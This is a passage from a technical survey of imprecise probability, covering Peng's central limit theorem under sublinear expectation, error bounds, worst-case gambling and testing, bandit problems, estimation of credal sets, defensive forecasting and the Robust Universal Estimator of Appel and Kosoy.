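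*Functional central limit theorem with mean-uncertainty under sublinear expectation* (2023) gives a counterexample showing that a finite upper variance alone is not enough for the theorem. To see how the theorem can fail, suppose that for every k ≥ 1 nature can choose a distribution that takes the values k and −k with probability 1/(2k²) each and is otherwise 0. All these distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the theorem would give a standard normal limit. But nature can use k = √n in all n rounds, and then the probability that all n rounds give 0 is about 0.37 for large n. The condition on the third moment excludes this family.

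### How fast the limit sets in

For convex φ, Fang and colleagues bound the error by

[(log n + 1)/√n] · (2 + U(|X₁/σ₊|³)) · (largest slope of φ),

where φ now applies to Sₙ/(σ₊√n). For the gambler after 10,000 tosses, this puts the upper expectation of |Sₙ|/√n within 0.61 of its limit. The true error is below 0.0001, so the bound is useful mainly for its order in n.

Convergence rates for general test functions took longer to prove, because the error depends on how smooth u is, and switching between variances makes u less smooth. Song (2017), in *Normal Approximation by Stein's Method under Sublinear Expectations*, obtained a rate of n^(−α/2) with an unspecified α between 0 and 1. In 2020, Nicolai Krylov proved a rate of n^(−1/6) that also holds when the lower variance is zero.

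The newest result nearly closes the gap to the convex case. Song (2026), in *A Berry–Esseen Bound of Order (1+log n)/√n for Peng's Central Limit Theorem*, proves that if σ₋ > 0 and the slope of φ never exceeds 1, the error is at most

(C log n + 2σ₊)/√n, where C = 8σ₊²·U(|X₁|³)/(πσ₋⁴).

The key step is to show that the second derivative of u changes with x at a rate of at most a constant divided by t. With k steps left, t is k/n, so replacing one step by its G-normal counterpart introduces an error of at most about n^(−3/2)·(n/k). Summing over k bounds the total error by a constant times log n/√n. Song leaves open whether the logarithm is necessary. The factor 1/√n cannot be improved, since coin tossing with a fixed stake already produces errors of that order for suitable φ.

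However, the constant C is large. For the gambler it is about 81, so the bound is 7.5 after 10,000 tosses and falls to 0.1 only after about 250 million. The theorem also does not apply directly to upper probabilities, because φ then jumps from 0 to 1. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp extends the theorem to the upper probability of exceeding a threshold, but only at the slower rate √(log n)/n^(1/4).

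### Ending ahead two times in three

What is the upper probability that the gambler's Sₙ/√n exceeds some threshold c? Here σ₋ = 1 and σ₊ = 2, and φ jumps from 0 to 1 at c. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the G-heat equation has the solution

u(t, x) = (4/3)·Φ((x − c)/(2√t)) for x ≤ c,

u(t, x) = 1 − (2/3)·Φ(−(x − c)/√t) for x ≥ c.

Below c, u is convex and solves the heat equation with standard deviation 2, and above c it is concave and solves the equation with standard deviation 1. At x = c both formulas give 2/3, their slopes agree and their second derivatives are zero. As t shrinks to zero, u tends to 0 below c and to 1 above it, which matches the initial condition.

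For other variance bounds, 2σ₊/(σ₊ + σ₋) replaces 4/3 and 2σ₋/(σ₊ + σ₋) replaces 2/3. The upper probability of exceeding any c ≥ 0, which is u(1, 0) here, is therefore

[2σ₊/(σ₊ + σ₋)] · Φ(−c/σ₊).

At c = 0 this is (4/3) × 0.5 = 2/3, although every toss is fair. At c = 3.92 it is (4/3) × Φ(−1.96) = (4/3) × 0.025, or about 0.033. A normal distribution with standard deviation 2, the largest allowed, gives only 0.025.

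Peng and Zhou (2019), in *A hypothesis-testing perspective on the G-normal distribution theory*, derive the formula and the strategy behind it. The strategy uses the high variance when the running total is at or below the target and the low variance when it is above. Two tosses are enough to show the effect. The gambler stakes 1.50 dollars on the first toss. After a win, a stake of 1 dollar keeps the total positive whichever way the second toss lands. After a loss, a stake of 2 dollars gives an even chance of finishing 50 cents ahead. The gambler therefore finishes ahead with probability 3/4.

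This is consistent with the zero mean because, with many tosses and a target of zero, the gambler ends ahead two times in three, by about 0.80√n dollars on average, and behind one time in three, by about 1.60√n dollars on average.

### What this does to confidence intervals

Suppose an analyst knows that n observations share an unknown mean and that each has a standard deviation between 1 and 2. Assuming a standard deviation of 2 throughout does not guarantee 95% coverage. Nature can make the resulting interval, the sample average plus or minus 1.96 × 2/√n, miss the mean with probability of about 0.067. This is twice the one-sided probability of 0.033, and Peng and Zhou's error bound shows that doubling overstates the limiting two-sided probability by less than 0.0001. Replacing 1.96 with 2.08 lowers the worst-case probability of a miss to 5%.

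More generally, a test with nominal error rate α that uses σ₊ can have a true error rate of 2α/(1 + σ₋/σ₊). This formula is exact in the limit for one-sided tests and very nearly exact for two-sided tests at small α. The rate never exceeds 2α, so the correction is modest when the analyst knows σ₊.

The extra errors come from variances that depend on earlier data. If the observations are independent in the ordinary sense, the usual test remains valid for large n even when their variances differ. Peng and Zhou give the example of an economist who surveys people about income, which varies more among older people. If the economist uses the answers so far to decide what age of person to survey next, this can produce false findings even if the analysis takes age into account.

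They also simulated a two-sided t-test at the 5% level, with standard deviations switching between 0.8 and 1. In a million repetitions, the test rejected a true hypothesis 5.65% of the time with 20 observations and 5.89% with 200. The data looked like a normal sample with constant variance, so an analyst would have had little chance of noticing that the variance changed.

An agent whose environment reacts to the past needs the same correction when it uses a normal approximation to test hypotheses. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality requires no correction, but it gives a looser bound. For the gambler, it bounds the probability of exceeding 3.92 by 0.15 instead of 0.033.

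### When the mean is uncertain too

If the coin may also be slightly biased, the mean gain per toss can lie anywhere between −0.10 and 0.10 dollars. After 10,000 tosses the drift can reach 1,000 dollars in either direction, while the random fluctuations have a standard deviation of 100 to 200 dollars. The drift can grow like n but the fluctuations grow only like √n, so the upper expectation of Sₙ/√n goes to infinity and Peng's theorem no longer applies.

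Fang and colleagues subtract a mean μᵢ that depends on the earlier observations, because nature can choose a mean different from any fixed one. They then study the sum of (Xᵢ − μᵢ)/(σᵢ√n). They use the solution of the ordinary heat equation at the current position to choose each μᵢ. They subtract the highest possible mean if a higher total would raise the expected value of φ, and the lowest if it would reduce that value, so nature gains nothing from drift. The scale σᵢ also adapts, depending on which means and variances can occur together.

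However, the centred sum is no longer the quantity an agent usually cares about. The corrections depend on φ and on known bounds for the mean, whereas an agent's total reward includes the drift. For rewards with uncertain means, the law of large numbers and its concentration bounds are therefore more relevant.

### Bandits in which the agent takes nature's place

A set of distributions can also arise from an agent's own options. If a slot machine has several arms with known payoff distributions, each strategy for choosing among them produces one distribution over sequences of payoffs. The maximum expected utility over this set is an upper expectation. Here the agent is the gambler and chooses the distribution itself, so no hostile or unknown nature is involved.

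Chen, Epstein and Zhang (2021), in *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits*, apply this idea to arms with equal means and different variances. The agent's utility depends on Sₙ/√n. The agent is loss-averse, meaning that it avoids risk when ahead of a reference point, seeks risk when behind, and weighs losses more heavily than equal gains. Chen and colleagues prove that the best achievable utility converges to a limit that depends only on the largest and smallest variances.

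When the agent knows the arms and the reference point is zero, an optimal strategy for long horizons is to pull the high-variance arm while the total is at or below zero and the low-variance arm otherwise. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the agent ends up pulling the high-variance arm a third of the time. Its utility approaches that of a riskless zero payoff, which is higher than either arm alone would give. But the theorem requires a special form of utility in which the degree of loss aversion matches the ratio of the two standard deviations.

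*Approximate Optimality and the Risk/Reward Tradeoff in a Class of Bandit Problems* (Chen, Epstein and Zhang, 2022) allows the arms' means to differ, but the agent again knows every payoff distribution. Utility depends on the average payoff and on the sum of the payoffs' deviations from their conditional means, divided by √n. In the limit, only the arms' means and variances matter. Suppose one arm has a mean 3 higher than the other and a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. An agent that subtracts α times the variance from the mean can optimally stay with one arm forever, the riskier one if α ≤ 1 and the safer one if α ≥ 1. If it penalizes only negative deviations and α is between 4/3 and 6, neither arm alone is optimal, and the agent has to switch between them as its results change.

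One version of the loss-aversion problem includes a limited form of learning. The agent knows the two variances but not which arm has which. It starts with a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. Chen, Epstein and Zhang prove that treating each choice as the last is optimal in the limit. Whatever strategy the agent follows, it becomes certain which arm is which, because a pull of either arm is evidence about both.

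Chen, Feng and Zhang (2022), in *Strategy-Driven Limit Theorems Associated Bandit Problems*, ask a similar question about means, namely which of two arms with equal variance has the higher one. Their rule pulls the left arm when a running statistic is below a moving threshold and the right arm when it is above. If the left arm is better, the rule pushes the statistic towards the centre, and its limiting distribution has a sharp peak. If the right arm is better, the rule pushes the statistic away from the centre, and the distribution has two humps. They base a hypothesis test on this difference in shape. But the statistic contains the conditional mean of every pull, so the experimenter must supply the two means and assume which arm has which before computing it.

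These theorems concern optimal utility or the distribution of a test statistic. They do not bound maximin regret, and the agents in both papers by Chen, Epstein and Zhang have ordinary probabilistic beliefs.

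## Estimating the range of possible means from data

The limit theorems so far assume that the lowest and highest possible means, a and b, are known. An agent with only a record of observations would have to estimate them. *Optimal Unbiased Estimation for Maximal Distribution* (Jin and Peng, 2016) proposes dividing the record into k blocks of n observations, averaging each block, and using the smallest block mean as the estimate of a and the largest as the estimate of b.

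### In what sense the estimate is optimal

By Peng's law, each block mean has approximately the maximal distribution on [a, b] when n is large. Jin and Peng therefore first study k independent variables Y₁, …, Yₖ that have exactly this distribution. They call an estimator f(Y₁, …, Yₖ) of b unbiased if its upper expectation equals b, whatever a and b are.

The upper expectation of f is its maximum over all points whose coordinates lie in [a, b], so an unbiased estimator f of b never exceeds b on such points. This bound must hold for every interval, including the one from the smallest to the largest of any k given numbers, so the value of f at those numbers is at most their maximum. The maximum is itself unbiased, so it is the largest unbiased estimator. It is therefore always at least as close to b as any other unbiased estimator, since none of them exceeds b. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation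 for Maximal Distribution under Sublinear Expectation* (2023) derives the same estimator by maximizing a likelihood.

"Unbiased" is a much weaker property here than in ordinary statistics, where it means that an estimator is right on average. Under the definition used here, the single observation Y₁ is an unbiased estimator of both a and b, because it can equal either. Jin and Peng show that the maximum of the observations, the best estimate of b, also has the maximal distribution on [a, b], so we know only that this estimate lies between a and b.

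### How far off the estimate can be

With real data, block means can also fall outside [a, b]. Let the overshoot be the amount by which the largest block mean exceeds b, or zero if it does not. Fang and colleagues prove that

U(overshoot²) ≤ C·k/n,

where C depends on a, b and the largest variance. The squared overshoot of the largest block mean is at most the sum of the squared overshoots of all k blocks, and each of these has an upper expectation of at most C/n. The same bound holds for the amount by which the smallest block mean falls below a. Both vanish as n grows if the number of blocks grows more slowly than their length.

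The sharper bound that Hu, Li and Li proved for a single average allows C = σ². The root-mean-square overshoot is then at most 0.05 for ten blocks of 1,000 coin flips, but for 100 blocks of 100 the bound is 0.5, which is useless. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality is less sensitive to the number of blocks. It shows that the upper probability of any block mean exceeding b by more than t is at most k·exp(−2nt²), so k could grow like any power of n.

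All these bounds limit only how far the estimate can lie above b, and it may lie well below b. Suppose an observer records 10,000 flips of a coin whose chance of heads may vary between 0.4 and 0.6. The table gives the normal approximation to the expected value of the largest block mean for three strategies of nature.

| Chance of heads that nature uses | 100 blocks of 100 | 10 blocks of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
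| 0.5 on every flip | 0.625 | 0.524 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 in turn | 0.623 | 0.524 |
| 0.4 for the first 5,000 flips, then 0.6 | 0.710 | 0.618 |

When nature always uses a chance of 0.5, the short blocks still give an estimate above 0.6. The mean of 100 flips has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the largest of 100 such means is typically 2.5 standard deviations above 0.5, so the estimate is close to 0.6 only by coincidence. Longer blocks reduce the noise, which lowers the estimate to 0.524, far below the upper limit.

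Each block mean is the average of the chances nature used in that block plus a martingale term, as in the proof of the law of large numbers, so the largest block mean estimates the highest average chance in any block. With ten blocks of 1,000 flips, the two differ by at most 0.055 with probability at least 0.95, whatever strategy nature uses. The estimate is therefore reliably close to 0.6 only if nature keeps the chance near 0.6 for most of some block.

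### What no record can reveal

An observer who separates odd flips from even ones would discover the alternating strategy at once, because the share of heads is 0.4 in one half of the record and 0.6 in the other. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, discuss the same example with chances of 1/3 and 2/3. They call it hidden heterogeneity, and use the term "selection rule" for a rule that picks out some of the observations.

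In some cases, no selection rule can detect the variation. Suppose that before each flip, the probability of heads is set to 0.4 or 0.6 by a separate fair coin toss that the observer doesn't see. The recorded flips then have exactly the same joint distribution as flips of a fair coin, so no method can tell the two cases apart, however long the record. If the probabilities vary in a way unrelated to anything the observer sees, the observer can learn only their average from the data.

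The data also can't reveal distributions that nature never uses, as in the earlier example of the urn that holds exactly 50 red balls every morning. A record can therefore show that a credal set is too narrow, but never that it is too wide. A definition of randomness in *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (2022) has the same asymmetry. It counts a sequence of zeros and ones as random for an interval if the long-run share of ones stays within the interval along every infinite subsequence that a fixed list of selection rules picks out. A sequence that is random for [0.4, 0.6] is therefore also random for every wider interval. The list must be fixed in advance, because a rule made up afterwards could pick out only the ones.

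Even if nature returns to every distribution in the set again and again, the overall frequencies may not reflect this. Fröhlich and Williamson prove this for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Let M be a set of distributions, and let N be any non-empty, closed and connected subset of the closed convex hull of M. Nature can choose a sequence of distributions from M that comes arbitrarily close to every member of M infinitely often, while the limit points of the relative frequencies are, with probability one, exactly the points of N. For the coin, N can be any single point or closed interval in [0.4, 0.6].

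An older estimator of interval-valued probabilities, from Walley and Fine's *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability* (1982), has the same difficulty. It estimates an event's lower probability as the event's smallest relative frequency since some starting time, which moves to infinity as the record grows. As *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) explains, the estimator succeeds in the sense that the lower probability of a miss becomes negligible relative to the lower probability of a hit. But for the coin both tend to zero, because a hit is very unlikely if the chance stays at 0.5 and a miss is very unlikely if it stays at 0.4. The guarantee therefore allows the estimate to stay at 0.5 forever. Fröhlich and Williamson also have a negative result about this estimator, though they argue that the result is less troubling than it looks.

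An agent can have low regret without learning the whole set, but it takes a risk if it treats an estimated range as its credal set. After 10,000 flips with a 0.5 chance of heads, the lower and upper estimates from ten blocks are about 0.476 and 0.524, so the agent would value a bet that pays 100 dollars on heads at 47.60 dollars. If the true set also includes 0.4, the chance of heads can later drop to 0.4, and the bet's expected value is then only 40 dollars.

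### Terán's counterexample to Peng's Monte Carlo method

In a 2009 survey and a plenary lecture at the 2010 International Congress of Mathematicians, Peng proposed computing upper expectations by simulation. The method uses the formula

U(φ(X)) = lim sup of [φ(X₁) + … + φ(Xₙ)]/n, as n → ∞,

which was supposed to hold almost surely when the Xᵢ are independent copies of X in Peng's sense. The lim sup is the highest limit point of the averages. The coin already causes trouble for this formula, because if nature always uses 0.5, the share of heads converges to 0.5 while U is 0.6. Terán, in *Sublinear expectations*, constructs a more extreme example, in which the formula fails for every possible outcome:

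1. An outcome ω is a non-negative integer, and U(X) is the highest value that X takes on any integer. The credal set contains every distribution on the integers.
2. Xₙ(ω) is the n-th binary digit of ω, counted from the right. For ω = 6, which is 110 in binary, the digits are 0, 1, 1 and then zeros forever.
3. Every digit can be 0 or 1, so the Xₙ are identically distributed, with L(Xₙ) = 0 and U(Xₙ) = 1.
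4. Every combination of the first n + 1 digits belongs to some integer. Maximizing over the digits one at a time therefore gives the same result as maximizing over all of them together, which makes the digits independent in Peng's sense.
5. The average of the first n digits can be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The upper expectation of φ of this average thus tends to the maximum of φ over [0, 1], as Peng's law requires.
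6. Each integer has only finitely many ones, so the average tends to 0 for every ω. The formula gives 0, but U(X) is 1.

Peng's law is compatible with the failure of the formula because the law concerns one value of n at a time. For every n, the integer 2ⁿ − 1 has ones in its first n binary places, but no integer has ones in all binary places.

A defender of the method could object that this sublinear expectation is badly behaved, because the event that ω exceeds m has upper probability 1 for every m, although no integer belongs to all of these events. Jin and Peng define a class of "regular" sublinear expectations that excludes such cases. Under a regularity condition, Zhang's strong law does imply that the averages converge to b with upper probability 1. But the formula then works only for some strategies of nature. Anyone who simulates the variables has to choose a strategy, and choosing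 the right one requires already knowing which distribution attains the upper expectation.

### When one fixed distribution generates the data

Convergence returns if the distribution is the same every time. Cohen (2017) makes this assumption in *Data-driven nonlinear expectations for statistical uncertainty in decisions*. Under each model in Cohen's family, all past and future observations are independent draws from one distribution. The set of models represents only the agent's ignorance about which distribution that is.

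In Cohen's example, one coin landed heads in 2 of 3 tosses and another in 2,000 of 3,000. Most people would rather bet on the second coin, which they know more about. But the estimated chance of heads is 2/3 for both, so an agent that relies on the estimate values the two bets equally. A Bayesian agent has the same problem, because the expected payoff depends only on the posterior mean of the chance of heads, not on how uncertain that chance is.

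Cohen's solution is to consider every possible chance q but to penalize those that fit the data badly. For N tosses with a share p̂ of heads, the upper expectation of a loss X is

max over q of { E_q(X) − [α(q)/k]^γ },

where α(q) = N·[p̂ ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q))].

Here α(q) is the logarithm of the ratio of the highest likelihood to the likelihood of q, so it is zero at q = p̂ and grows with the amount of data. The constant k > 0 sets how averse the agent is to uncertainty, and γ ≥ 1 sets the shape of the penalty. In the limiting case γ = ∞, the penalty becomes a cutoff, so the agent considers every q with α(q) below k without penalty and ignores the rest. Cohen shows that only this case satisfies positive homogeneity and therefore gives a sublinear expectation.

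For large samples, a cutoff of k = 2 corresponds roughly to a 95% confidence interval. With this cutoff, the first coin's chance of heads may lie between 0.15 and 0.98, and the second coin's between 0.65 and 0.68. A cautious agent therefore values a bet that pays 100 dollars on heads at about 15 dollars for the first coin and 65 dollars for the second.

Cohen proves that, for bounded payoffs, these valuations converge to the expected value under the true model. The proof requires that k grow more slowly than N and that the average log-likelihoods converge at a definite rate, uniformly over the family of models. In well-behaved parametric families, the gap between the upper expectation and the ordinary estimate shrinks like 1/√N with the cutoff and like 1/N with γ = 1.

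The method can fail for unbounded payoffs even when the true model is fixed. If the data are normal with unknown mean and variance, and γ = 1, the upper expectation of the next observation is infinite for every sample size. This happens because a larger variance makes the mean harder to estimate, which raises the upper expectation in proportion to the variance, while the penalty for a large variance grows only logarithmically.

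The result also depends on the distribution never changing. After 10,000 flips with half heads, Cohen's interval at k = 2 runs from 0.49 to 0.51, whether the chance of heads was 0.5 throughout or alternated between 0.4 and 0.6. If the chance then stays at 0.4, the interval excludes it. Cohen acknowledges the worry, which goes back to the economist Frank Knight, that observations at different times may follow different models, but answers that statistical inference is impossible without presuming some homogeneity in nature. Peng's independence also requires some homogeneity, since the credal set stays the same, but the example of nature's secret coin shows that this is not enough to recover the set.

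### Defining the set by the data

Some researchers avoid the problem by not assuming a hidden credal set behind the data. In *Towards a Frequentist Interpretation of Sets of Measures*, Fierens and Fine (2001) treat the whole set, rather than any single member, as the right description of a source whose frequencies never settle. They compute the relative frequencies after each observation, leave out an initial stretch, and take the convex hull of the rest. They then enlarge this set in case the record is too short to show every distribution.

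Fierens and Fine tried the method on about 5.5 million vowels from internet job postings, sorted into three groups and cut into blocks of 250,000. The set built from the first nine blocks overlapped substantially with the set built from nine later ones but did not match it. They concluded that a set meant to cover future data would need enlarging. They had almost no analysis of the algorithm's properties, so how much to enlarge the set is a matter of judgement.

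Fierens, Leonardo Rêgo and Fine later turned from overall frequencies to frequencies along selection rules. Fröhlich and Williamson illustrate the reason with two coins whose chances of heads are 1/3 and 2/3. If the coin being tossed is switched at ever longer intervals, the overall share of heads can keep moving between 4/9 and 1/2. If a bookmaker takes this interval as the range of fair prices, a gambler who knows which coin comes next can win without limit by betting on heads whenever the 2/3 coin is due. Overall frequencies are therefore a poor basis for bets against anyone who sees more of the pattern.

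*Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) assumes no random mechanism. It starts from a single infinite sequence and defines the credal set by the limit points of the sequence's relative frequencies. The upper expectation of a loss is then the highest limit point of its running average. This leaves no hidden set to estimate, but a finite record still cannot determine the limit points, because enough new data can always move the average.

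### Credal learning theory

In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues use credal sets for supervised learning. The learner has several training sets, perhaps from different hospitals, each generated by its own distribution. It builds a credal set from these, for instance by fitting a distribution to each, mixing each fitted distribution with a small share of an arbitrary one, and taking the convex hull of the results. The learner then receives n new examples, all drawn from one member P of the credal set, and picks the prediction rule that makes the fewest errors on them.

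In the simplest case, the class of rules is finite and some rule makes no errors under P. A rule with an error rate above ε fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). Adding this up over the B rules that might have such an error rate shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate is at most

[ln B + ln(1/δ)]/n.

In the classical bound, B is the number of rules in the class. Caprio and colleagues count only the rules that are bad under at least one extreme point of the credal set. With a million rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the classical bound is 0.017. If only 1,000 of the rules are bad in this sense, their bound is 0.010.

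This improvement is less useful than it seems. B is smaller than the number of rules in the class only if some rule has a negligible error rate under every distribution in the credal set. A learner that knows the set could in principle calculate such a rule without any new examples. When no rule is perfect, Caprio and colleagues obtain a bound of order √(ln B/n) on the excess error over the best rule, where B is a different count. They also give a version for infinite classes.

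If later examples come from another member Q of the credal set, the bound grows by the set's diameter in total variation. This diameter is the largest difference between the probabilities that two members assign to the same event. With a diameter of 0.2, a bound of 0.010 becomes 0.210, and more examples from P cannot bring it below 0.2.

All of these results except the classical bound assume that the new distribution belongs to the credal set. Caprio and colleagues leave guaranteeing that it does to future work. Any such guarantee would need an assumption that links new sources to old ones, because the training sets alone do not constrain a distribution that has not produced data.

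## Forecasting when each hypothesis describes the world only in part

A forecaster cannot learn a whole credal set from data, but can start from a list of candidate hypotheses and use the data to tell them apart. Each hypothesis may leave much of the world unspecified. For a sequence of zeros and ones, for example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 1" allows any values for the odd-numbered bits. If this hypothesis is true, a good forecaster should eventually expect a 1 in every even place, whatever the odd-numbered bits are.

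A Bayesian forecaster can miss this pattern because each of its hypotheses must assign a probability to every bit. Suppose it starts with equal belief in two hypotheses. Under A, each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and every even bit is 1. Under B, each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.1 and each even bit is a fair coin toss. If the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, …, A gives each pair of bits probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and B gives it 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so every pair shifts the odds towards B by a factor of 4.5. The forecast for even bits therefore tends to 0.5, even though A predicts all of them correctly with certainty.

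Enlarging the class of hypotheses does not by itself solve the problem. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied Solomonoff induction, which mixes all computable hypotheses about a sequence and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In their example, each bit at an even position repeats the bit before it, and the bits at odd positions are arbitrary. They use the predictor's own forecasts to choose odd-position bits for which it never fully learns this rule. At infinitely many even positions, the probability it gives the correct bit is below 1 by at least a fixed margin. This version of Solomonoff induction gives some probability to the sequence ending. When Lattimore and colleagues rescale the forecasts to remove that probability, the predictor learns every computable rule that predicts selected bits without error.

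The problem also comes up in practice. For example, a program that reads handwriting has to predict which character an image shows, but not which image comes next.

### Forecasts that no bet can beat

Bets suit partial hypotheses well, because a bettor can bet on some events and ignore the rest. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game between a forecaster and a skeptic. Before each bit y, the skeptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p. The forecaster then chooses p, and the skeptic gains S(p)·(y − p). A positive stake is a bet on 1 at the price p, and a negative stake is a bet against it. If S is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent a gain:

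- If S(p) = 0 for some p, it forecasts that p, and the skeptic stakes nothing.
- If S is positive everywhere, it forecasts 1, so the skeptic has overpaid or breaks even.
- If S is negative everywhere, it forecasts 0, with the same result.

The forecaster may have no safe choice of p if the skeptic's bet does not vary continuously with p. For example, a skeptic could bet on 1 whenever p is below 0.5 and on 0 otherwise. If each bit is then 1 exactly when p is below 0.5, the skeptic gains at least half the stake every time.

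The method makes no assumption about the bits, but the quality of its forecasts is limited by the bets they have to withstand. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives an example in which the forecaster only has to keep its average forecast close to the share of ones. It can do this by repeating the previous bit, with an error of at most 1/T after T rounds. But on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, this forecaster gets every bit after the first wrong, so a skeptic who bet on 1 in every even-numbered round would win every time.

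Takemura extended the result from bits to outcomes in any compact metric space, according to *Predictions as statements and decisions*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies a related idea to mathematics. Its "logical inductor" sets prices for mathematical sentences so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit them. This method is also called Garrabrant induction.

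### Convergence to every true hypothesis

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) combines this kind of market with credal sets. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. Kosoy proves that, for any countable list of such models that meet a mild condition on how each set changes as observations arrive, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge with probability one to every true model on the list. The observations may come from any distribution in a true model, and they may even depend on the forecasts.

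The proof gives each model its own bettors. If a forecast lies outside a true model's set, the Hahn–Banach theorem supplies a bet that costs less than its expected payoff under every distribution in the set. For example, if the model is "every even-numbered bit is 1" and the forecast gives the next even bit a 0.8 chance of being 1, the bet could be a ticket that costs 0.8 and pays 1 if that bit is 1. A bettor who kept buying such tickets would gain 0.2 on each. But the forecaster sets prices at which all the bettors together make no profit, whatever happens. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. One bettor can profit only from the losses of others, whose budgets are limited, so no bettor's profit can grow without bound. The forecast therefore has to approach the true model's set.

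Incomplete models can express more than rules for selected bits. In one of Kosoy's examples, each of three possible observations has probability at least 0.1. This is true of any process seen through a sensor that gives a random reading 30% of the time.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence for the forecasts. It also uses a weaker distance than total variation, the distance in which Bayesian forecasts converge when one of their hypotheses is exactly right. Informally, the forecaster has to choose in advance how far into the future its predictions should be reliable.

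### The Robust Universal Estimator

Appel and Kosoy turn the market into an explicit algorithm, the Robust Universal Estimator, with error bounds. The algorithm also allows for actions. In each round, it forecasts a single distribution over outcomes, F(a), for each action a. The agent then acts, and the outcome changes the bettors' wealth.

The algorithm needs a measure of how far a forecast is from a credal set. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q is

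D²(p, q) = 1 − sum over all outcomes o of √(p(o)·q(o)).

The squared distance between two distributions is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The squared distance D²(p → C) from a distribution p to a credal set C is the squared distance from p to the nearest member of C. For a coin, a forecast of 0.7 has a squared distance of about 0.0055 from the interval [0.4, 0.6], and a forecast of 0.5 has distance 0.

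Appel and Kosoy also define the distance from one credal set to another as the largest distance from any member of the first set to the second set. The distance from [0.4, 0.6] to [0.3, 0.7] is zero, because the wider set contains the narrower one, but the distance in the other direction is positive. This asymmetry is useful because a forecast does not conflict with a hypothesis whose set contains the forecast's set.

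The bettors have a total wealth of 1. With N hypotheses, they are:

- One bettor for each hypothesis, with starting wealth 1/(2N).
- A pessimistic bettor, with starting wealth just under one half, which bets that rewards will be lower than forecast.
- A uniform bettor, with a tiny starting wealth, which bets that all outcomes are equally likely. It ensures that the forecast never gives an outcome probability zero, which would lead to division by zero.

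The forecast for an action is the distribution p that minimizes

[sum over the other bettors of wealth × 2D²(p → bettor's credal set)] + pessimist's wealth × ε × Eₚ(reward),

where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is √(ln 2/T) for T ≥ 3 rounds. Wealthier bettors pull the forecast harder towards their own sets, and the pessimist pulls it towards low rewards.

After an outcome o, the algorithm multiplies the wealth of each hypothesis's bettor by

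√(q(o)/F(o)) + D²(F → C),

where C is the credal set for the action taken, F is the forecast for that action, and q is the member of C nearest to F. The same rule applies to the uniform bettor. The algorithm multiplies the pessimist's wealth by 1 + ε × (forecast reward − actual reward).

Together, these two rules keep total wealth at 1 whatever the outcome. At the minimum, shifting a little probability towards any outcome does not change the sum to first order. Appel and Kosoy differentiate the sum and find that, for each outcome, this condition is equivalent to the bettors' new wealth adding up to 1 if that outcome occurs.

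For example, suppose two bettors each own half the wealth, and ignore the pessimist and the uniform bettor. The first bettor's hypothesis puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second's puts it between 0.7 and 0.9. The forecast is then 0.651, about halfway between the two intervals. The first bettor owns 0.481 of the wealth after heads and 0.536 after tails. If the actual chance of heads is 0.5, the first bettor's hypothesis is true, and that bettor gains 1.7% on average in this round. As the first bettor's wealth grows, the forecast moves towards 0.6.

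If the forecast lies in a bettor's credal set, then q = F and the multiplier is 1, so the bettor neither gains nor loses. For example, the bettor for "every even-numbered bit is 1" neither gains nor loses on odd-numbered bits, because its credal set there contains every forecast.

### Inaccuracy and optimism

Appel and Kosoy track two errors, each averaged over the agent's possible actions in a round and then summed over all rounds. Inaccuracy is the squared distance from the forecast to a true hypothesis's credal set. Optimism is the forecast reward minus the expected reward under the distribution nature uses. The agent's total expected reward is therefore the total forecast reward minus the optimism.

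When hypotheses are credal sets, a forecast can have low inaccuracy but high optimism. This can't happen when each hypothesis is a single distribution, because a forecast close to the actual distribution also gives nearly the right expected reward. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a true hypothesis is that one arm of a slot machine pays at least 0.7. The arm pays 0.8 every time, and the forecaster keeps predicting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so its inaccuracy is zero, but its optimism grows by 0.1 per pull, or 1,000 over 10,000 pulls. An agent that believed the forecast might pass up another arm that pays 0.85.

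The pessimist prevents this. With T = 10,000, ε is about 0.0083, so each such pull multiplies the pessimist's wealth by 1.00083. It starts with about half the total wealth and would hold all of it after about 830 such pulls. That is impossible, so the forecast must come down before then.

Forecasting the average of past outcomes would not be safe either. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 for 5,000 rounds and 0 for the next 5,000. The running average falls only slowly after the change, so its forecasts exceed the rewards by a total of about 3,500.

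The pessimist also affects the forecast when several hypotheses are true. In the earlier urn example, one hypothesis put the probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6, and another put it between 0.5 and 0.7, so both allow any forecast from 0.5 to 0.6. If a bet on red pays 1, the pessimist lowers the forecast to about 0.492 in the first of 10,000 rounds. This is close to 0.5, the bet's worst-case value under the more favourable hypothesis.

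For every true hypothesis and every way the agent might choose its actions, Appel and Kosoy prove two bounds, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

inaccuracy ≤ ln(2N/δ)

optimism ≤ √T·(2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

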